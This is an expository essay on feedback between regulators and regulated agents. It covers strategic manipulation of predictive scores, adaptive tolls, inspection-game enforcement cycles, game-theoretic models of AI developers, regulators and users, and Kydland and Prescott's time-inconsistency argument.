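Surprisingly, the regulator may prefer to let firms lead. Suppose it predicts firms' safety from one indicator they report, using the formula score = θ × indicator. Honest reports have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best θ for them is 1. Each firm wants a high score and can inflate its indicator by up to three units. If all firms inflate by m, the best-fitting θ is 1/(1 + m²), so inflation raises the average score by m/(1 + m²). This gain is largest at m = 1, because the regulator lowers θ as inflation grows. Firms that lead therefore inflate by only one unit. Firms that follow take θ as given and inflate by the full three units, so a regulator that leads has to allow for that.

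| | Regulator leads | Firms lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of the indicator | 3 | 1 |
| Weight θ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average gain in score | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Regulator's avoidable loss | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Both sides do better if the firms lead. The numbers follow from a general result that Zrnic and colleagues prove for linear regression, in which who leads doesn't change the losses when firms can inflate by one unit or less. They also prove that in a logistic regression model neither side does worse when the agents lead. In simulations of that model, both sides did clearly better with agents leading when manipulation was easy and few people deserved a good score. The difference disappeared when manipulation was harder or most people deserved a good score.

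However, the formula in the linear example has no constant term. With one, the regulator could subtract the average inflation from every score and lose nothing, whichever side moved first. This would not undo the damage in the logistic model, where only people who deserve a bad score inflate their data. The linear example also requires the firms to act together. If all the others inflate by one unit, a single firm among thousands gains by inflating by three, since it hardly affects θ. Agents can lead if they coordinate, as the Uber drivers did, or if there are only a few of them.

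Zrnic and colleagues assume that the agents' speed is fixed. They point out that if both sides prefer to lead and can choose how often to move, each may slow down to make the other follow, which could prevent any interaction.

### A charge that moves slowly

A regulator that sets a tax or toll can change what people want to do, instead of only predicting it better. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, propose a scheme with two speeds. Agents learn quickly, in almost any way they like, while a planner slowly moves a charge towards each agent's externality, the extra cost that its activity imposes on others. Each round,

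new charge = (1 − β) × old charge + β × externality,

where β is now the fraction of the gap that the planner closes.

If this process settles, the charge equals the externality. One more unit of activity then costs the agent what it costs society, so the agent's best choice is also best for society. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a paper on game theory and machine learning, describes a case with two roads. One road costs each driver x, the share of traffic that uses it, and the other always costs 1. Without a toll, everyone takes the first road because it is never worse, and the average cost is 1. A planner would divide the traffic equally, which lowers the average cost to 0.75. The paper notes that closing this gap requires a toll, and that drivers who are better at optimising would not close it.

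On the first road, an extra driver raises everybody else's cost in proportion to the traffic already there, so the externality is x. With a toll of p, drivers settle where x + p = 1, or x = 1 − p. The planner's update becomes

new p = p + β(1 − 2p).

Each round multiplies the toll's distance from its best value, 0.5, by 1 − 2β. The costs in the table exclude the toll, which only moves money from drivers to the planner.

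| Round | Toll, β = 0.25 | Share on first road | Average cost | Toll, β = 1 | Share on first road | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.81 | 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 62.5% | 0.77 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 56.3% | 0.75 | 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

With β = 0.25, the gap between the toll and 0.5 halves every round. With β = 1, the planner charges for the congestion it has just measured, everyone leaves the road, and the planner then removes the toll because the road is empty. This cycle repeats forever, and the average cost is never lower than it was without a toll. The toll converges for any β strictly between 0 and 1, and 2β acts as the loop gain.

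The alternation continues only if both sides adjust quickly. Suppose the planner keeps β = 1 but drivers close only a quarter of the gap to their settled choice each round. The toll then goes from 1 to 0.75, then 0.625, and approaches 0.5. In this example, the toll settles if either side moves only part of the way each round.

### What the proofs require

The convergence proofs assume that the planner adjusts much more slowly than the agents. Both sides take smaller steps over time, but the planner's steps shrink faster, so the ratio of its step to the agents' step approaches zero. For example, the agents might close a fraction 1/k^0.6 of the gap in round k and the planner a fraction 1/k. In round 100 these are about 6 percent and 1 percent. The charge then hardly changes while the agents learn.

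The agents' learning must also lead to a single Nash equilibrium whenever the charge stays fixed. The slow movement of the charge must itself be stable when the agents are assumed to be always at that equilibrium. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) restates the theory and extends it to more complicated road networks.

| Setting | Paper | Convergence |
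|---|---|---|
| Agents whose costs depend on their neighbours' choices | 2025 | From any start, if influence between agents is mutual and not too strong |
| Competing firms whose output pollutes | 2022 | From any start, if the weight on pollution exceeds the fall in price per unit of output |
| Parallel roads between two places | 2022 | From any start |
| General road networks | 2025 | Only from tolls already close to the best ones |

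These conditions are sufficient, but some are stricter than necessary. In the pollution model, for instance, a direct calculation shows that a slowly moving charge converges for any positive weight on pollution. In general networks, convergence is guaranteed only if the tolls start near the best ones. This restriction is more worrying, because a planner who doesn't know the best tolls can't tell whether the starting tolls are close enough.

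A planner who adjusts tolls by checking whether a small change lowers total cost can get stuck, and charging for the externality avoids this. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two identical roads. If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, all drivers take the cheaper road, and a small change in either toll moves nobody. The planner sees no improvement and stops, with total cost at twice its minimum. Charging for congestion would instead bring the tolls together, because one road is crowded and the other is empty.

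But the planner has to know the externality. For a road, it can calculate this from traffic counts and the rate at which congestion slows cars. For electricity, it may need to know only how total demand affects the public cost. In other settings it needs the agents' marginal costs, which firms usually keep private.

### Learning the agents' costs as well

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the planner a way to learn those private costs from how agents respond, for agents who don't affect one another. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the method to agents who do. In some rounds, the planner sets charges at random and uses the responses to estimate the agents' costs. In the other rounds, it sets the charges that would be best if those estimates were right.

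The planner learns more from random charges, but they produce worse outcomes, so it uses them only when its information has grown too slowly. In the later paper, the squared error of the estimates shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds, and the average regret shrinks almost as fast. The share of rounds with random charges also falls. If it follows the theoretical rate exactly, it drops by a factor of about five between round 100 and round 10,000.

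This method requires the planner to know less, but the speed at which agents adjust matters again. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that agents are at equilibrium in every round, and the earlier paper calls the immediate best response an idealisation. If the planner changed charges before agents had settled, it would mistake an incomplete response for a weak one. The method also assumes that costs follow a formula of known form with fixed coefficients. A public authority would also struggle to defend taxes that it had drawn at random.

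*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) allows for agents who are still learning. Its planner changes the charge more slowly than the agents adapt. The planner doesn't need to know how they learn, but it needs a cautious estimate of a range that contains the best charge. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers agents whose choices affect both present costs and later conditions. These agents choose a whole plan in advance, and the paper leaves to future work the case of agents who revise their plans as events unfold.

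None of these agents tries to influence the planner. But a haulage company that supplied most of the traffic on a toll road would notice that making fewer trips today lowered tomorrow's toll. An agent that looks ahead like this might also respond falsely to random charges so that the planner learns the wrong costs. The proofs therefore suit large populations of small agents better than industries with a few large firms.

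### When developers move faster than the law

AI developers change their products much faster than legislatures change laws, so the legislature leads, according to Zrnic and colleagues' argument. Leading may help the legislature because developers have to take the law as it stands, but a leader finds its best rule through many revisions, and a law that changes every few years provides very few. Leading also doesn't guarantee a better result than following. An agency that could update its technical requirements every month would be closer to a follower, and a few large developers might then adjust their conduct to bring about the requirements they preferred.

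A slow legislature also differs from the slow planner in the two-speed papers. The planner measures behaviour every round and deliberately takes small steps, while a legislature may do nothing for years and then make one large change based on old evidence. Long intervals give people time to settle, but they don't make each change smaller. With β = 1, the toll alternates between 0 and 1 whether the planner revises it every week or every ten years.

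As in the audit loop, small steps leave the planner further behind a moving target. If the best toll rises by 0.02 each round, the planner ends up 0.04 behind with β = 0.25 and 0.2 behind with β = 0.05. With the ever smaller steps used in the convergence proofs, the planner would fall further and further behind. Those proofs assume an unchanging world, where caution only delays convergence, and that assumption fits AI development poorly. A regulator of AI probably needs to keep its step size above some minimum, even though it will then never settle exactly.

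Changing the rule slowly can't help if the agents would keep changing their behavior even under a fixed rule. Maheshwari and colleagues state that their scheme cannot converge if the agents' learning doesn't settle when the charge stays constant. Simple learning rules settle in many kinds of game, but not all.

The problem can arise with just two competing developers, each choosing design A or B. The first wants to differ from the second, and the second wants to copy the first. Every month, each picks the design that would have been best against the other's previous choice. If both start with A, the first switches to B, the second follows, the first returns to A, and the second follows again. Both are back on A after four months, and an equal charge on both designs does not change this cycle.

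Suppose design A is the harmful one. A regulator that looks every four months sees the same choices each time and would conclude that behaviour had settled. Depending on when it started, it may find both firms using A at every inspection, or neither, although each uses A half the time. Averaging over every month would give the right figure, and a charge on A that outweighed the benefits of copying and standing out would end the cycle. If the firms responded to the average of each other's past choices instead of the latest one, their long-run shares would approach one half each. To find out which of these situations it faces, a regulator has to observe behaviour more often than it changes the rule, and revising the rule less often is not enough on its own.

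## Enforcement and violation that follow each other in cycles

A firm wants to break the rule only if nobody inspects it, and an inspector wants to inspect only if there is a violation to find, much like the two developers who kept switching designs. Unlike the tax authority in the audit loop, which set its strictness by a formula, inspectors here respond to their own incentives, so enforcement rises and falls as those incentives change.

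### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation the inspection game. Suppose a firm gains 10 by violating a rule and pays a fine of 50 if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the inspector 4 and always shows whether the firm complied. Catching a violator is worth 20 to the inspector, perhaps as a bonus or credit with superiors.

No pair of fixed choices can last. If the firm always violates, the inspector inspects. The firm then does better to comply, so the inspector finds nothing and stops inspecting, and the firm does better to violate again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds that neither can gain by changing. Violating brings the firm 10 − 50 × the inspection rate, which is zero when inspectors check 20 percent of firms. Inspecting brings the inspector 20 × the violation rate − 4, which is zero when 20 percent of firms violate.

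In general, the inspection rate equals the gain from violating divided by the fine, and the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch. Each side's behaviour therefore depends only on the other side's payoffs.

| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| The fine doubles to 100 | 10% | 20% |
| The gain from violating doubles to 20 | 40% | 20% |
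| The reward for a catch doubles to 40 | 20% | 10% |
| The cost of an inspection halves to 2 | 20% | 10% |

The second row gives the political scientist George Tsebelis's argument. *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut, 2006) quotes him as concluding that "penalty has no impact on crime". *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) contrasts this with the economist Gary Becker's older theory, in which the chance of getting caught is fixed and a higher fine always deters. In Tsebelis's argument, inspectors react to what firms do. A higher fine deters firms at first, but inspectors then find fewer violations and cut back on inspections, and violations return to their old level.

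Field studies do not settle whether harsher sentences affect crime. Rauhut and Junker cite a large review that found no consistent effect, along with several studies that did find one. Even a clear finding of no effect would only weakly support Tsebelis, because offenders may not know what the penalties are.

His result also depends on how the inspector is paid. If inspectors keep 40 percent of every fine, a fine of 50 brings them the same 20 as before, but doubling the fine now doubles their reward, and violation falls to 10 percent. The result also holds only while the fine exceeds the gain from violating. With a fine of 8, every firm violates even if inspection is certain, so raising the fine from 8 to 50 cuts violation from 100 percent to 20.

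Another assumption is that inspectors decide each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. If an inspectorate could commit itself to checking 21 percent of firms, a firm would lose half a unit on average by violating, so no firm would violate. But the inspectors would then spend 0.84 per firm and catch nobody, so inspectors whose reward depends on catches would soon stop unless somebody else held them to the rate. Such a commitment does make a higher fine useful. If the fine doubles, checking slightly more than 10 percent of firms is enough, and full compliance costs about half as much to maintain.

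### Why the two rates circle

Neither side has much reason to stay at the equilibrium. Andreozzi (2002) points out in *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law* that players can guarantee themselves their equilibrium payoff by choosing the strategy with the best worst-case outcome. Here a firm that always complies gets zero for certain, which is also its average payoff at the equilibrium. The same is true of an inspector who never inspects.

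Andreozzi therefore asked what happens in two large populations whose members gradually switch to whatever currently pays better. He used replicator equations, the tool that Itkin used to study delay. With x for the share of firms that violate and y for the share that inspectors check, the equations for the example are

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(10 − 50y)

rate of change of y = y(1 − y)(20x − 4).

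Suppose violation jumps to 40 percent while inspection is still at 20 percent. The two rates then pass through the following points and return to the first.

| Violation | Inspection | What pays at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | Inspecting, so inspection rises |
| 20% | 32% | Complying, so violation keeps falling |
| 7% | 20% | Not inspecting, so inspection falls |
| 20% | 11% | Violating, so violation rises |

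The cycle stays the same size. The quantity x²(1 − x)⁸y⁵(1 − y)²⁰ is constant along any path and largest at the equilibrium, so a system that starts elsewhere can never reach the equilibrium. It follows a closed loop that depends on where it starts, and a disturbance moves it to another loop, where it stays. The equilibrium is not stable in the sense of the audit example, but the system does not spiral away from it either.

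Over a full cycle, inspection and violation each average 20 percent. The first equation implies that the logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes at the rate 10 − 50y. Since x ends the cycle where it began, 10 − 50y must average zero, so inspection must average 20 percent. The same reasoning gives the average for violation, so doubling the fine still doesn't reduce violation in the long run. Andreozzi found that the average violation rate equals the equilibrium rate even if some players always make the safe choice. If 30 percent of firms always comply, for example, the others violate about 29 percent of the time instead of 20.

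These cycles arise even without a lag, because each side's incentive depends only on what the other side is doing. When violation has fallen back to 20 percent, inspection is at its peak, so violation keeps falling. In the audit loop, each level of strictness produced its own violation rate. Here, all firms eventually violate if inspectors hold their rate at 19 percent, and none do if they hold it at 21 percent.

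For the same reason, slow adjustment by one side doesn't help here, although it did in the toll schemes. If inspectors adjust at a quarter of their previous speed, a small cycle takes twice as long, but violation still swings between 7 and 40 percent after the same disturbance.

### What damps the cycle and what amplifies it

Swings in the basic model neither shrink nor grow, so even small changes to the model can make them do either. They shrink if an activity becomes less attractive as more people take part in it. Suppose an inspection costs 3 + 5y instead of 4, because a busy inspectorate has to pay overtime. The cost is still 4 at the equilibrium, but small swings now shrink by about 40 percent every cycle. Differences between firms can have a similar effect, because a moderate inspection rate then deters only the firms with little to gain.

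Random behaviour also damps the cycle. Rauhut and Junker simulated 1,000 potential offenders and 1,000 inspectors for 1,000 rounds. Each agent estimated the other side's behaviour by averaging all its past experience, then chose the action with the higher expected payoff. Without randomness, crime and inspection swung widely around their equilibrium rates. When Rauhut and Junker added random errors to the agents' estimates or decisions, the swings soon became much smaller, but the average rates of crime and inspection also shifted.

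The simulation also shows that a long memory alone is not enough to steady behaviour. Beliefs can settle while behaviour keeps jumping from one extreme to the other, as with the inspectorate that refitted its forecast to all past data. A fixed-length memory is worse in the replicator model, because it acts as a lag, and any lag in that model makes the swings grow.

Revising behaviour in rounds rather than continuously has the same effect. If a full cycle takes about 32 rounds, small swings grow by 2 percent per round and nearly double with each cycle. Committing to a fixed inspection rate above 20 percent stops the cycle altogether, because firms no longer have a changing rate to respond to.

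### Laboratory tests

Rauhut and Junker tested the theory with 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz, and the researchers then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, a computer formed new groups of two thieves and two inspectors. Each thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one thief and received 10 points for uncovering a theft. After 15 rounds, the fine rose from 6 to 25 points in the first experiment and fell from 25 to 6 in the second.

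The theory predicts the same theft rate under both fines. The observed figures in the table are ranges that contain the middle half of the 15 rounds.

| | Fine of 6 | Fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, first experiment | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, second experiment | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, first experiment | 48–56% | 31–40% |
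| Inspection, second experiment | 54–64% | 42–56% |

As Tsebelis predicted, inspectors inspected less when the fine was high, but the drop was far smaller than the theory predicts. Contrary to his prediction, theft also fell. In an earlier analysis, Rauhut estimated that the higher fine reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15.

The subjects responded only partly to their incentives. Under the low fine, about half of the thieves were inspected and thieves gained an average of about 2 points per theft, yet roughly a third of the potential thieves did not steal. Under the high fine, the inspection rate was 40 percent and thieves lost an average of about 5 points per theft, yet more than a third of the potential thieves still stole.

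Rauhut and Junker compared two explanations. In one, people misjudge how often the other side inspects or steals, but choose correctly given their estimate. In the other, randomness affects the whole decision. The second model matched the data well when randomness and calculation had about equal weight, while the first did not match at any level of error. They conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. That is plausible, but they chose the amount of randomness to fit these results, and they acknowledge that the simulation's outcome depends on the kind of randomness they assumed.

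The experiments provide little evidence about cycles because fifteen rounds under each fine, with new partners every round, are too few to distinguish a slow cycle from learning. They do suggest that real inspectors react less to falling violation than theory predicts, which would make a cycle slower.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, describes the same paradox for inspectors. If inspectors and the people they inspect try to outsmart each other, paying inspectors more for each violation they catch doesn't lead to more inspections. In the paper's numerical example, it reduces violations instead.

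### Users, developers and regulators

Several research groups have extended the inspection game to AI and added users, who decide whether to adopt a system and thus whether anyone earns money from it. The researchers assumed the payoffs and did not measure what safety costs a developer or what a regulator gains by catching a violation. The models can therefore show which incentives produce a cycle, but not whether real regulators have those incentives.

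*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents the first of these models. Users choose whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to build it safely, and regulators choose whether to pay to enforce the rules. Members of each group copy peers who do better. Safe development costs a developer 0.5, and an enforcing regulator can impose a penalty of 1.5 on an unsafe developer. Regulators receive funding when users adopt AI.

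In the basic version, regulators get the funding whether or not they enforce, so enforcement only costs them money. They stop enforcing, and developers stop building safely, however severe the penalty. Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first pays regulators a bounty for catching unsafe developers. The second makes trust conditional, so that users adopt a system only if the regulator has a good reputation. The next table applies their formulas to a population in which all users are willing to adopt. It assumes a bounty of 1.5 after the cost of punishing, and funding of 4.

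| Version | Gain from enforcing if all developers comply | Gain if none comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version, enforcement costs 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | No enforcement |
| Bounty, enforcement costs 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | Cycle |
| Bounty and conditional trust, enforcement costs 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | Enforcement always pays |
| Bounty and conditional trust, enforcement costs 5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | Cycle possible |

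With a bounty alone, the regulator's reward disappears when developers comply, as in the inspection game. Enforcement and unsafe development then follow each other in cycles, and on average over the long run, a third of regulators enforce and a third of developers cut corners. Doubling the penalty would halve enforcement but not change unsafe development. Once all users trust, the equations used by Alalawi and colleagues are those of the inspection game, so the size of the cycle depends on the starting point. The cycle is therefore not one that nearby paths approach, although Alalawi and colleagues call it a stable limit cycle. From other starting points, trust collapsed and both regulators and developers gave up.

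Conditional trust breaks the cycle because a regulator that stops enforcing loses its funding even if every developer is complying. In simulated populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, this could produce full trust, enforcement and safe development when enforcement was cheap, but not when it cost 5, which was more than the funding was worth. Conditional trust also requires users to know which regulators enforce the rules, which is difficult when experts struggle to evaluate the systems themselves.

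Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, let journalists and other commentators supply this information. A commentator can pay to investigate either developers or regulators, or can guess and risk its reputation. When users follow its advice, investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the sum of the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that good governance depends on managing these costs and rewards.

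The model assumes that a commentator who guesses without investigating is equally likely to be wrong whatever developers do. But if nearly all developers build safely, a commentator who recommends every product without investigating is nearly always right. Investigation would then no longer be worthwhile, just as with inspection in the basic game, and the cycle could return, this time between commentators and developers.

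In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) have users do the checking. A user deals with the same developer over many rounds, and trust means checking less often. They varied the cost of checking and the penalty for unsafe systems, and found three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that are popular, and safe systems that are popular. Safe systems become popular only if the penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally.

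The first condition follows from the payoffs. Suppose adoption is worth 4 per round to a developer, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty is 0.3. Over ten rounds, an unsafe developer earns an average of 3.7 from users who never check but only 0.37 from users who check and leave after the first round. A safe developer earns 3.5 from either. Checking therefore keeps developers safe, but once they are safe, it is a wasted expense. Users stop checking, and cutting corners becomes more profitable again. A penalty above 0.5 makes safety more profitable even when nobody checks. This works partly because the model applies the penalty automatically whenever somebody adopts an unsafe system, as if the regulator had committed itself to enforcing the rule every time.

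A government can also have reasons to keep enforcing that don't depend on catching violators. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a government, AI companies that produce true or false content, and users who adopt it or not. The government receives an extra return when it regulates and users adopt true content. Its gain from regulating therefore rises with compliance, instead of falling as it does for an inspector rewarded for catching violators, and this removes the source of the cycle.

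Full compliance is a stable equilibrium if all three of these conditions hold. For companies, the market return, the reputation they would otherwise lose, and the government's rewards and penalties must add up to more than the cost of accurate content. Adopting true content must be worthwhile for users, and regulation must benefit the government more than it costs. Even then, the system may not reach full compliance. The state with false content, no users and no regulation is also stable if regulation costs the government more than it brings without the extra return and false content harms users enough.

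Stability is not always desirable. In *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), an AI agent that seeks users' approval competes with one that audits its own actions for harm. Once enough users have chosen the audited agent, it almost certainly takes over permanently. If its audit misjudges what the community values, the community is left with the resulting harm.

### Language models as players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replaced the equations with language models. They described the game of Alalawi and colleagues in a prompt and had three copies of the same model play the user, the developer and the regulator, without communicating. The models were GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both much less capable than the models of 2026. They varied the bounty, the cost of enforcement, the harm from unsafe AI and whether trust was conditional.

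In single-round games, conditional trust, the main remedy, had opposite effects with the two models. It made the GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. With Mistral Large, users stayed away, and developers and regulators neglected their duties. When the researchers gave one player a personality, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user, most games with conditional trust ended in distrust with either model.

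In games of ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first but less over time, while the users it played showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and compliance dipped at first and then recovered. Ten rounds may cover only part of a cycle, so neither pattern shows whether play would settle at a rest point or keep cycling. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflect attitudes from their training data as well as the stated payoffs, but they did not test this. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how particular language models play a game described to them than of how regulators behave.

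*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the joint evolution of AI development and regulation as an open research question. Budget records would be a useful place to start studying it. If a regulator's funding and staff shrink after a few quiet years, its incentives resemble those of the inspector whose income depends on catching violators. If funding and staff stay the same, there is less reason to expect a cycle.

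## Responding to the rule expected next

In the inspection game, firms respond to the inspection rate they currently face. A firm choosing equipment to last ten years cares at least as much about the rules of later years, so it tries to predict them. The regulator's future decisions therefore influence behaviour before the regulator has made them. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that when people anticipate policy in this way, a government can do badly by choosing the best action at every moment, even if it means well and knows exactly what its actions will do.

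### Time inconsistency

Their simplest example is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People who foresee this build their houses, and the government then provides the protection.

Suppose 100 families would each gain 3 by moving to the plain. Floods would then cost each family 10, unless the government spends 600 on a levee that prevents all damage.

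| Outcome | Families' gain | Flood damage | Cost of levee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All move, no levee | 300 | 1,000 | 0 | −700 |
| All move, levee | 300 | 0 | 600 | −300 |

Before anyone moves to the plain, the government's best plan is to refuse to build a levee. If the families believe it will refuse, they stay away, because each would lose 7 on balance by moving. But once 100 families live there, a levee that costs 600 prevents 1,000 of damage, and a government that looks only at what it can still change will build it. The refusal is time-inconsistent, meaning it is the best plan when the government makes it but not when the government has to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building houses on the plain would solve the problem.

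Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains if anyone can copy it, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invent less. Governments recognise this and keep patents in force. Kydland and Prescott thought governments were less careful with oil companies in the 1970s. Supporters of a tax on "excessive" profits argued correctly that it could not change past investments, but companies that expected more such taxes had less reason to look for new oil.

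### The case against control theory

Standard control theory assumes that the next state of a system depends on its present state and on the actions taken so far. A controller can then plan backwards from the end, choosing the best action for each possible state. Kydland and Prescott used a two-period model to show that this method fails when people look ahead, because their decisions in the first period then depend on the government's policies in both periods.

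When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past. The government therefore chooses p₂ so that a small change in it would no longer raise S, either directly or through x₂. A government planning from the start would also count

(effect of p₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S).

The two choices agree only if this product is zero, either because people ignore future policy or because their early decisions don't affect society. In the flood plain example, p₂ is the levee and x₁ is the decision to move.

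Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, given the past and given that later governments will choose in the same way. A government following such a policy weighs all the future effects of its decision and ignores only the effect that people's expectation of that decision has already had.

They also applied the argument to inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when people forecast inflation correctly, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government wants no inflation and 3 percent unemployment, and minimises the sum of the squared deviations from these targets. If people expect inflation of e percent, the government's best choice is inflation of 1 + e/2 percent.

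| | Inflation | Unemployment | Sum of squared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect none, and the government surprises them | 1% | 4% | 2 |
| People foresee the government's choice | 2% | 5% | 8 |
| The government is bound to zero inflation | 0% | 5% | 4 |

The first outcome cannot last, because people learn to expect inflation. They end up at the second, where inflation is higher than if the government had no choice, and unemployment is no lower. This equilibrium is stable and easy to learn, because the slope of the map from expected to actual inflation in the learning model is 1/2.

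Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that used control theory to set an investment tax credit. Firms adapted to the new policy, economists re-estimated how firms invest, and the government computed a new policy from the estimates. In most cases this process converged, but they always found another simple rule that did better, usually by a wide margin. The resulting rule resembles a performatively stable rule, which fits the behaviour it produces without being the best available. In one example, the economy became steadier in the first two rounds, then deteriorated and ended up worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the economy's swings grew with every round.

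Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments cannot use control theory to plan an economy if people form rational expectations. They recommended comparing whole rules and choosing a simple one, so that everyone can see when the government departs from it. They also suggested that Congress could make new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. This delay differs from those that destabilise the audit loop because it applies only to changing the rule. The existing rule can still adjust interest rates every month, although a bad rule would also stay in force for two more years.

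### The replies

The claim challenged a practice at the Federal Reserve, where staff had used optimal control to prepare policy recommendations since 1972, according to Neck's *The Contribution of Control Theory to the Analysis of Economic Policy*. Prescott also made the case in a separate conference paper, and John Taylor responded in a comment, *Control theory and economic stabilization* (1977). In *Estimation and Control of a Macroeconomic Model with Rational Expectations* (1979), Taylor estimated a small model of the American economy in which people forecast correctly, and used it to calculate the best monetary rules. He could then show how much output stability a central bank has to give up for more stable prices, and compare the results with actual policy and with constant growth of the money supply.

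This method starts with a possible rule, works out what people would correctly expect under it, calculates the results, and then does the same for other rules. People need to know how the bank will react to events that have not happened yet, so a list of planned interest rates is not enough. As Taylor told Nelson (2025), in *From Friedman to Taylor*, "you can't really think about policy without a rule" in such models. Kydland and Prescott had themselves recommended comparing rules, so part of the dispute was about what counts as control theory.

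The audit loop shows what the method adds. Suppose that violations fall by b for each unit of present strictness and by c for each unit that firms expect next round. If A is the error with no audits in either round, then

error = A − b × (present strictness) − c × (next strictness).

The authority still adds K times the error to strictness each round, and firms know this. Substituting its rule for next round's strictness gives the loop gain

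g = (b + c)K / (1 + cK).

An authority that knows only the long-run response, b + c, would expect a loop gain of (b + c)K.

| What firms do when they expect a stricter rule | b | c | K | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply early | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.09 |
| Violate more while they still can | 2 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.33 |

The first loop looks unstable but settles almost at once, because firms do part of the correcting before the rule tightens. The second diverges, although it looks safe, because firms rush to use the laxer rule before it ends. The authority then sees more violations and plans a larger increase, which makes the rush worse. The first loop is stable for any positive K, but the second is stable only if K is below two thirds. Anticipation can therefore help or harm a regulator, depending on whether firms prepare for a stricter rule or rush to use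 the laxer one, as AI developers might by stockpiling chips.

Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that Kydland and Prescott wrongly generalized a valid result. Two control engineers, Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz, had already published the central idea in 1973. They showed that when a leader announces a plan and a follower responds to it, the plan that is best at the start is generally no longer best if the leader recalculates later. The economist Guillermo Calvo pointed out in 1978 that this inconsistency disappears if something obliges the government to keep following its original plan. The mathematics for finding that plan comes from control theory, and Kydland and Prescott helped develop it in a later paper.

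Chatelain and Ralf also separate time inconsistency from the problem in the simulations where the swings grew. In those simulations, the government mistakes behaviour shaped by its last rule for the way the economy would behave without any policy, and bases a new rule on that mistake. The Lucas critique describes this error. A government that understood how firms respond would avoid it even if it could not bind itself.

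The inflation example works only if the government aims for less unemployment than the economy can sustain. The economist Alan Blinder objected that wars, oil shocks and the collapse of fixed exchange rates explain the inflation of the 1970s without that aim. He added that the American and British authorities brought inflation down sharply soon after the paper appeared, despite the supposed temptation. Taylor argued in 1983 that societies had found ways to keep to the better policy in other well-known cases, so it was hard to see why they would not do the same with inflation.

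Chatelain and Ralf report that leading journals nevertheless published little research on feedback policy during the 1980s, while central banks kept using it. Taylor (2007) called this period the field's "dark ages" in *Thirty-Five Years of Model Building for Monetary Policy Evaluation*.

The claim that control theory cannot guide policy has been refuted, but the problem of commitment remains. In the first row of the audit table, firms comply early because they expect a stricter rule. Once they have complied, the authority may see no reason to impose the rule, and firms that foresee this will not comply early. Neck suggests treating such problems as dynamic games, in which the policymaker is one of several players rather than an outside controller. This approach accurately describes the authority's temptation to drop the rule but does not remove it.

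Chatelain and Ralf find that a policymaker has little incentive to recalculate its plan after a small shock, or soon after making the plan. If recalculating has a fixed cost, the policymaker is most likely to do it after a large shock, partway through the return to equilibrium, when the losses from changing policy and from missing the target are about equal. A regulator that has kept to its rule through several quiet years has therefore not shown that it would do so in a crisis.

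### The ratchet effect

Firms may also hold back because they expect the regulator to respond to good results with stricter rules. If a factory halves its emissions this year, the regulator learns that this is possible and may require it next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, which Martin Weitzman analysed in *The Ratchet Principle and Performance Incentives* (1980).

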